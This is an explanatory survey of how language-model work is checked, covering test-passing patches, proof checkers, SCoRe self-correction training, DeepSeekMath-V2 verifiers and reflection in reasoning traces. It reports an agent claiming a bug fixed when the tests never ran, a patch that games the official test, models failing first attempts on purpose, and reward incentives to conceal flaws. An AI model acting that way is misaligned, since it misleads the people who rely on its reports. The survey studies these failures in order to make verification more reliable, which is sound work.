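*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces a case in which a model's patch passed the official test without fixing the bug. The bug was in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory for a while, and a "flush" command sends it out at once, but Django's flush command did nothing. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, left the command broken and made Django flush after every write instead. The official test writes some text, gives the flush command, writes more text and checks whether a flush has happened at any point. It failed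 on the original code but passed on both the official fix and Qwen's patch. The patch also caused a crash with outputs that can't flush, which had worked before.

Qwen and a second small model, Devstral, made 12 attempts at three other tasks. Four ended with both required checks passing, but all 12 results failed broader existing tests. In another case, Devstral's edit broke code that the testing program needed, so the tests never ran, but Devstral still reported the bug as fixed. Gao chose the tasks to study how such failures arise, so these counts don't measure how often they happen, and the strongest agents of 2026 probably do better. But a stronger agent that sees only a passing test still lacks evidence that its code would pass broader tests.

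### Proof checkers and what they accept

A formal proof checker is much stricter. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, in which every step must follow fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a model's tendency to make things up then hardly matters, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Using it also avoids the reasoning errors that another language model can make when it acts as the judge.

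A proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Accounts of the proofs' length differ. The title of Smith (2026) is *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length at a billion lines.

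According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 MB, each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible inputs. The proofs don't establish that the output is correct, so a library that decodes images could get every color wrong and still satisfy them. They also assume a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system, so they don't directly cover the same library compiled for another chip.

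Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the point is sound. A checker can establish that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, but can't establish that the specification matches what anyone intended.

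The faulty median function shows how easily this goes wrong. A reasonable-looking specification would require the result to come from the list, with at least half of the values no larger than it and at least half no smaller. The function meets this specification for every non-empty list. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, and three of the four values are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. A model could prove that the function meets the specification, and the checker would rightly accept the proof, but a user who expected 2.5 would still get 3. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, a single misunderstanding can affect all three without the checker rejecting a draft.

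## SCoRe: training a model to correct its second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to improve its own answers without outside help such as search engines or test suites, which aren't available for every question. Their method, SCoRe, developed at Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first.

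The model solves a problem, receives an instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and writes the solution again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, where n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder of 192 as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, to get 24, and then gave the right answer, 3.

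### Why copying good corrections wasn't enough

A simpler approach is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In STaR, the model answered many problems and revised its answers, and the researchers trained it only on the cases where it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They did this three times. In Pair-SFT, they trained the model on pairs made up of a wrong answer and a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

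The table gives the results on 500 test problems, with the published percentages of changed answers converted to counts.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 13 | 11 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
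| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

Without training, the model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first. The best fine-tuned version gained 1.8 points by correcting 27 answers and spoiling 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning mostly made the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones, and hardly increased the number of wrong answers it fixed.

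Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own. The same happened with code. A fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

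The other cause is that the model learns to keep its first answer. The fine-tuned models often returned their first solution unchanged, and Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs didn't fix or spoil any of the 500 answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids training the model on outdated mistakes, because the model practices on answers it has just written. But this alone doesn't stop the model from repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to fix its mistakes or by giving its best answer first and then copying it. Only the first is self-correction, and training seems to lead the model to the second.

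### Two stages of training

SCoRe's first stage makes copying unprofitable. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then maximizes the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ × D(y₁)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its first answer have moved from those of the original model. β₂ sets the size of the penalty (0.1 for math). Because the penalty discourages changes to the first answer, the model has to increase its reward by improving the second. This keeps the first answers mediocre, which gives the model many mistakes to practice correcting.

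The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. It maximizes the average of

r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) − β₁ × (D(y₁) + D(y₂))

The penalty is now much weaker (β₁ is 0.01), so the first answers are free to improve. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards before the penalty:

| First and second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second | Bonus | Second attempt's total |
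|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right both times | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the first answer was right or wrong, the bonus widens the reward gap between a right second answer and a wrong one from 1 to 11, without changing which second answer is best. The second attempt therefore counts for far more in training, and a successful correction gets a higher reward than a right answer that the model merely repeated.

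Under the rewards in the table, a model could also earn more by failing on purpose the first time, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 over both attempts, while two right answers earn only 2. SCoRe largely removes this incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the first answer earns 1 or 0 whatever happens next. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they saw models degrade their first answers in this way while working on a related method.

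### 15.6 points or 4.4

Kumar and colleagues report in their abstract that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than its first attempts, and after training they scored 4.4 points higher. A user who asks the trained model to check its work therefore gets a gain of 4.4 points, not 15.6.

Most of the 15.6-point gain came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. The untrained model's starting point was also unusually low, perhaps because the instruction hinted at an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same model lost only 1.0 point.

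SCoRe raised the recovery rate from about 10% to 14.5% and cut the harm rate from 30% to 2.3%. If the new rates stayed the same, a second attempt would raise accuracy when first-attempt accuracy was below about 86% and lower it when first-attempt accuracy was above that.

The gain on code was larger. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval without showing it the tests. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Before SCoRe training, it rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. Its first attempts were slightly less accurate after training, so the whole improvement in final accuracy came from revision.

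They then removed parts of the method and repeated the MATH test.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| With STaR as the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

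Both the first stage and the bonus seem to help, though a difference of two points is only ten problems. The last row is the most useful for judging SCoRe's practical value. A model trained just to answer well scored 61.8% in a single attempt. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher, or 13 more problems, but its two attempts use roughly twice the compute.

SCoRe did better than voting alone when both used 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

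### Where the method stops working

During training, SCoRe needs a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained model works without one, so this is still intrinsic self-correction, but the requirement limits which tasks it can be trained on. Math problems with known answers and code with tests qualify, while legal advice and essays mostly don't. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) extended the approach to writing code that reproduces a chart from its picture.

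Kumar and colleagues trained the model on only two attempts per problem, which they attributed to infrastructure limits. When they let the trained model make ten attempts at MATH problems, its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off. The model without SCoRe training never regained the accuracy of its first attempt.

Long answers cause another problem, because the second attempt has to fit in the same context as the first. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) used SCoRe as a comparison on newer reasoning models, which write much more before they answer. It had to double the length limit to leave room for a rewrite, but many rewrites still got cut off.

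Training can't make up for missing ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean. The models didn't learn to correct their mistakes in Korean, and their reasoning didn't improve much.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the answer

Unlike SCoRe, several later methods have the model state whether its first answer is right, and reward it when its verdict is correct.

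In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on examples in which it solves a problem, checks its answer and tries again if the check fails. The wrong attempts came from the model itself, and the training skipped over them so that the model wouldn't learn to reproduce them. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based either on the final answer alone or on every solution and check. Both versions corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than fine-tuning alone.

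*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites S²R as showing that reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning, makes self-correction usable. The accuracy figures are less clear-cut. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.0% to 49.6% with fine-tuning, then to 55.0% with reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% with fine-tuning and gained only 2.8 more points with reinforcement learning. Much of the fine-tuning gain probably had little to do with correcting errors, since the standard instruction-following version of the same model already scored 83.2%.

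Ma and colleagues also found that models asked to check an answer tend to solve the problem again. When Llama did this, its verdicts were more accurate overall than when it checked without re-solving (80% against 66%), but it caught fewer of the wrong answers (67% against 78%). They chose checking without re-solving for training because it was less biased towards approving the answer.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, had the model revise an answer only when it judged the answer wrong. They rewarded its judgments and answers together in a single training stage, and compared the result with their own version of SCoRe because DeepMind's code isn't public. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent.

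| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | Llama 3 8B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, average of four math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| One attempt | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two attempts, no special measures | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

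PAG had the highest final accuracy each time, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On the two MATH tests, SCoRe did no better than plain reinforcement learning on two attempts, which is expected to produce a model that just copies its first answer. The model trained with plain reinforcement learning did change its answers less and less during training, but it still gained about two points from revision. SCoRe's extra stage and bonus may therefore matter less for these models than they did for Gemini, or the reimplementation may be weaker than the original.

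PAG's clearest advantage is in detecting errors. After PAG training, the 7B model recognized 76% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% before training and 15% after SCoRe training. This suggests that SCoRe can teach a model to improve its answers without teaching it to say which ones are wrong. The smaller SCoRe model's verdicts were right only 8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to give a readable verdict in most cases.

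Jiang and colleagues also had to keep the reward for the model's verdict on an answer separate from the reward for its later answers. When a later right answer could raise the reward for the verdict, the model began to call every answer wrong, because that always got it another try.

Other papers combine solving and checking in different ways. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) rewards both at the same time, and found that checking improved faster. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains the model to check first, or alternates between the two tasks. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, 2025) trains a separate critic for code and rewards feedback that leads another model to a correct revision. *Learning to Correct* (2026) allows more attempts but gives the model an outside verdict after each one, so it trains a different skill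 from SCoRe's. The methods that reward correctness still need a way to establish it during training.

### A second look at fine-tuning

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, got much better results from fine-tuning on a model's own successful revisions. The main difference is that they told the model whether its first answer was right. After a wrong answer, they added a sentence saying that the response was incorrect and the model would start over. After a correct answer, the model only had to rephrase it.

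Training on about 6,000 such examples raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight math and code tests from 49.8% to 57.6%, compared with 53.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the model was told whether its first answer was right, revising raised its score on competition problems by 5.0 points, up from 1.1 before training. The model didn't have to decide which answers to leave alone in that setting, so these gains don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' results.

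He and colleagues then used the reviser to train the model's first answers. The reviser receives an attempt and whether it was right, then computes probabilities for each next token. The model learns to match those probabilities without being told whether the attempt was right. This raised the average to 60.3% and roughly halved the length of the responses, which had grown because the model kept revising itself. Because the first answer is better, the user may not need a second.

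In a small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), however, training on verified corrections made two Qwen3 models less accurate at continuing from an error than the standard training did. The test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the models could already answer about nine in ten of them.

### Keeping a right answer under challenge

SCoRe trains a model to respond to a generic instruction, not to an argument. Abbasloo and Cheng retrained two open models with it, then showed them first answers together with written arguments for a different answer. When the first answer was right and the argument wrong, Qwen3-8B kept the right answer 53% of the time before SCoRe training and 50% after it. Gemma-2 9B improved from 25% to 32%. SCoRe had nevertheless made both models better at answering questions unaided.

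Their own method has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the answer reached by that argument is right, and then answer again. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer. It also penalizes abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid correction equally.

With this training, both models kept 89% of their right answers when the challenge was mistaken. But they accepted correct challenges to wrong answers less often. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 84% to 58%, and Gemma's from 93% to 63%. Each model's average of the two rates still rose, from 69% to 74% for Qwen and from 59% to 76% for Gemma, so both got better at telling good challenges from bad ones. But a version of Qwen that had to give a ruling and got no reward for it did just as well on that average. The reward for ruling correctly seems mainly to have made the model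 keep its answers more often, including the wrong ones.

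## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to check its own proofs

SCoRe's training requires problems whose answers a program can check, but a written proof has no single answer to compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ almost entirely, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to judge proofs, then used it to train another to write and judge its own proofs.

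DeepSeekMath-V2 reports that when the proof-writing model, or generator, was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could repair those flaws once they were pointed out. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so a formal proof checker can't check them.

### A verifier, and a check on its reports

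Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition math. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and math experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error scored 0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and scores the proof. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

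A verifier can earn this reward in full even if the errors it reports don't exist. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by zero in step 4. A verifier that also gives it 0, but reports a nonexistent error in step 7, gets the full reward. To prevent this, the experts also rated the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then made the meta-verifier's rating a factor in the verifier's reward.

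With this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the real improvement may be smaller. The extra check mainly protects against false alarms, because if the verifier overlooks a flaw, its report contains nothing about that flaw for the meta-verifier to check.

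### What an honest self-assessment earns

The generator must write a proof, assess it in the same format as the verifier, and give it a score. Write *s* for the verifier's score of the proof, *s′* for the generator's own score, and *m* for the rated quality of the self-assessment. For a response in the right format,

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

Take a proof whose true score is 0.5, and assume the verifier scores it correctly and *m* is 1. The proof itself earns 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the generator claims that the proof is perfect, it is off by 0.5 and earns another 0.12, for a total of 0.50. If it admits the flaw and gives itself 0.5, it earns the full 0.24, for a total of 0.62. The other cases work the same way:

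| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the generator earns the most when its assessment of its proof agrees with the verifier's. Writing a hopeless proof and correctly rating it as wrong earns only 0.24. Shao and colleagues wanted the generator to find and fix flaws before answering, and doing so with a half-right proof raises the reward from 0.62 to 1.00.

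But "honest" here means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw in the proof and scores it 1, the first row applies. A generator that reports the flaw then earns at most 0.88, while one that says the proof is perfect earns 1.00. The reward therefore encourages the generator not to report flaws that the verifier misses.

The training data can also pass on blind spots. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new scored proofs to train on. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the human scorers. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it got a 1, the score for a correct proof. Shao and colleagues say these labels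 agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof whose flaw every check missed would still have been labeled correct.

### Sixty-four proofs, each checked 64 times

In the simpler way of using the trained model, the model writes a proof and assesses it, then receives both as input and tries to fix the problems it identified. It stops when it gives the proof full marks or reaches a limit of eight attempts. Repeated attempts help partly because a hard proof may not fit in a single response, which is limited to about 128,000 tokens.

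For the hardest problems, the researchers ran a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks before any revision.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found flaws.
3. The model writes a new proof for each pair, and these join the pool.
4. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

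The same model writes and checks the proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that searching for a proof this way could cost about $3,000 per problem.

Human experts graded some of the results, and DeepSeek's own verifier graded the others.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Human experts |
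| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Human experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Human experts |
| 91 in-house problems, no revision | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024, with repeated revision | Scores rose as the limit on attempts rose | DeepSeek's verifier |

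The model's strong results come from contests. The best human score on that Putnam was 90, but the contestants had only a few hours and could not try thousands of proofs. The Putnam problems had also been public for almost a year, so the model may have seen solutions in training.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy versions of this verifier and the other two models had not been trained this way. The revision experiment has a similar weakness, since a score could rise partly because the revised proofs were better at satisfying the verifier.

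### Reaching the same score by prompting

A few months earlier, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) had also reported solutions to five of the six IMO 2025 problems, without any training. Three existing models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each solved the same five.

In their procedure, the model writes a solution and tries to improve it. With a different prompt, it then acts as a grader and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. After an optional step that removes mistaken complaints, the model revises its solution. The program accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times. Without this procedure, the models had earned between 21% and 38% of the points, even when each wrote 32 solutions and submitted the one it judged best.

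Huang and Yang judged their own IMO solutions, which they published in full. The evaluation project MathArena independently tested their procedure by running their code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university-level contest held after the model's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it.

The procedure did far worse on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade it on 30 problems of up to the hardest IMO level, 18 of them newly written. It scored 24.8%, compared with 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9% on the same set, but it used a different model and perhaps ten times the budget, so the gap doesn't measure how much the training contributed.

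### A gold medal in 2026

Several later systems use the same cycle of writing, checking and revising. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused DeepSeek's pipeline with a 30-billion-parameter model. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two research systems, Danus and Ansatz, that keep a shared store of intermediate claims and add new ones after a language model has approved them. Reusing stored claims saves work on long proofs, but a wrong claim could affect every proof that uses it.

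The best-documented successor is from the chip company Nvidia. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They entered it in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. It solved four problems and got one point on each of the other two.

Nvidia's system uses three versions of one model. All three write proofs, and two of them each check every proof eight times. The search accepts a proof only if all 16 checks give it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward but set the weight on self-assessment to zero, so training didn't reward the generator for judging its own proofs well. They didn't test the system with that reward, but a model can evidently reach gold level without it when separate calls check the proofs.

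The 16-check rule is very strict. In an audit of 300 proofs, it rejected 81.3% of the correct ones and accepted 1.1% of the flawed ones. When Moshkov and colleagues relaxed the rule to require 14 of 16 passes, it rejected 59.4% of the correct proofs and accepted 17.0% of the flawed ones. They preferred the strict version because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while a wrongly accepted one can end the search.

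### Does passing every check make a proof correct?

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which discusses AI tools for economic theory, warns that a verifier's failure to refute a claim doesn't certify it. Passing many checks is still evidence, and its strength depends mostly on whether the checks can fail independently.

If each check has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a majority vote over 64 checks would almost certainly pass the proof, while a rule that rejects the proof after any complaint would catch the flaw 99.9% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that, in practice too, majority voting barely improved a model's verdicts, while rejecting on any complaint improved them steadily as the number of checks grew.

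They did better still by checking the whole proof first and then smaller and smaller parts of it. On the IMO 2025 problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points by itself, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 when smaller parts were checked too. The researchers did the grading themselves, and the scores come from one run on six problems, so the exact gains are uncertain.

The 99.9% figure assumes that every check is a fresh chance to notice the flaw. If the model can't see the flaw at all, the 64th check is as useless as the first. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this does to reliability. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are correct before checking, and *mₖ* the average chance that a wrong proof passes all *k* checks. If correct proofs always pass, then

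chance that a proof is correct after passing *k* checks = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *mₖ*)

Suppose half the proofs are correct and a wrong one has a 30% chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, *m₅* is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, and a proof that passes five checks has a 99.8% chance of being correct. But some errors are easier to notice than others. In Han's example, the average chance of passing is still 30%, but it varies from one wrong proof to another. A proof that passes five checks then has only a 95.3% chance of being correct, and one that passes ten has a 98.2% chance, compared with 99.999% if the checks were independent. Proofs with easily noticed errors fail early, so the wrong proofs that remain are mostly ones the checker is bad at judging.

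If the checker can never detect the flaw in some share *b* of the wrong proofs, *mₖ* can't fall below *b*, no matter how many checks are run. If *b* is 10% and half the proofs are correct, the probability that a proof that passes every check is correct can't exceed 91%. On a hard problem where only one proof in ten is correct, it can't exceed 53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why 64 clean checks are weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the model can barely solve the problem.

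In a run that Moshkov and colleagues audited, 25 proofs passed all 16 checks. A jury of three models from other companies gave full marks to 23 of them, took one point off another for a formality, and gave the last one 0. That proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, but eight further checks by the third version of Nvidia's model also gave it full marks. The rule requiring a proof to pass all 16 checks accepted only 1.1% of the flawed proofs, but two of the 25 proofs it accepted were flawed.

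The jury also makes mistakes. At the IMO, both the jury and Nvidia's verifier put the system's total at about 32 points instead of 30, because both gave too much credit on the two unsolved problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". Expert labels aren't fully reliable either. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected, and concluded that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them.

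### When revision makes an error harder to see

Revision can make the problem worse, because the model keeps changing the proof until the grader finds no more errors. Dang and colleagues call the result a "cognitive well", where the solver and the grader converge on the same wrong solution. They report that Huang and Yang's procedure gave full marks five times to solutions for 28 of the 30 hard problems, and that most of these solutions were completely wrong.

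That is partly a fault in the prompts. Huang and Yang told the solver to present partial results if it couldn't finish, and told the grader to look for unjustified steps. One solution that was explicitly marked as incomplete passed five checks in a row, perhaps because the grader found nothing wrong with the steps it contained. When Dang and colleagues ran the procedure themselves, this was the only wrong solution they saw it accept, though they used an automatic grader that misses some errors.

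Huang and Yang had written that if the verifier misses a critical error, running it a few more times "would very likely catch it". They based this on watching the verifier work and hadn't measured it. It is probably true of errors the model sometimes notices, but the 28 problems suggest that there are many errors the model misses every time.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a system tested on 18 research projects that mathematicians had proposed. The system's verifier accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it examined, and the mathematicians confirmed all 17. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked these proofs, but the checker didn't see the writer's reasoning. The checker also had separate tasks, such as comparing the problem statement word by word to make sure the proof hadn't changed the question.

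So a shared model doesn't always lead to shared mistakes. But with only 17 cases, the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. The real uncertainty is larger because QED solved only five of the projects, so several of the proofs probably concerned the same project.

### Checks that fail in different ways

Han recommends making the checks more different from one another rather than adding more of the same. Nvidia's audit supports this. One version of its model accepted eight flawed proofs after checking each one eight times. The second version used in the contest rejected six of them after eight more checks, while the third, also using eight checks, rejected only two.

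Dang and colleagues' system changes the checker's input by taking an unproven claim out of a stalled proof and giving it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, without the surrounding argument. Another copy tries to prove the opposite. If the opposite is true, this shows that the solver's approach was wrong, which rereading the proof might never have revealed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method raised the score on the 30 hard problems from 34.3% to 55%, even though the version without it could use at least as many tokens. An automatic grader with reference solutions gave both scores.

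When a problem has a final answer, a model can also check its work backwards from that answer. In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models check whether an answer satisfied the conditions in the question before checking the reasoning, with software for the exact calculations. The method corrected 40.3% of wrong answers and made 4.1% of right ones wrong. Checking only the reasoning corrected 51 fewer answers out of 1,190 and made just as many right answers wrong.

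## Do reasoning models catch errors while they write?

DeepSeekMath-V2 checks a proof after finishing it, but a reasoning model can also write "wait" and redo a step partway through its reasoning trace. Models fix some errors this way. Once a model has reached an answer, though, most of its checking just repeats that answer.

### Most reflection confirms the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change their answers as they write. They ran eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five collections of math problems and gathered 3,427 traces from each model. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then marked every line in each trace that gave a candidate answer, meaning the answer itself or a result from which it followed trivially. Marking these lines didn't require solving the problem. When people checked 426 of the marked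 answers, they agreed with the marking in 94% of cases.

Kang and colleagues count everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. They compared each candidate with the next, and in over 90% of cases the answer stayed the same, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, the answer changed from wrong to right in less than 2% of cases. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

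The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. A trace that reaches the right answer and restates it five times adds five confirmations to the count, even though it had no error to correct. A fairer estimate comes from one of the models, Qwen3-8B, which scored 80.9% when a program stopped it at its first candidate answer and 84.7% when it could continue. Reflection therefore removed about a fifth of its errors.

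The models produced more candidate answers on the easier problems, even though the hard ones needed the extra effort more. On the hard problems, they spent more of the trace getting to a first answer.

### Why models keep checking, and what happens when they stop

Models may keep reconsidering an answer because it conflicts with their initial quick guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, estimated these guesses by making models answer 64 times without reasoning. For one competition problem, DeepSeek-R1's guess was about 20, but it reasoned its way to the correct answer, 211, and then kept reconsidering. Models wrote at least 21% more on the half of the questions where their guesses were furthest from their final answers than on the other half.

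The researchers then deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had reached an answer. This cut the rest of its reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. They take this as evidence that the question keeps leading the model back to its guess. But a model that can't see the question also has less to check its answer against, which alone might make it stop sooner. A second experiment supports their explanation better, because training the model towards wrong guesses made it reflect more.

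If most reflection is repetition, a developer can save money by cutting it short. Kang and colleagues used two small models to do this. One detected candidate answers as they appeared, and the other predicted from the question whether reflection was likely to help. A program then stopped Qwen3-8B at its first or third candidate, depending on the prediction. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means about a fifth more wrong answers. A milder setting saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

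*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model tends to give the word "wait" a lower probability when it is about to confirm what it has already written than when it is about to do some other kind of checking. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and left their accuracy nearly unchanged.

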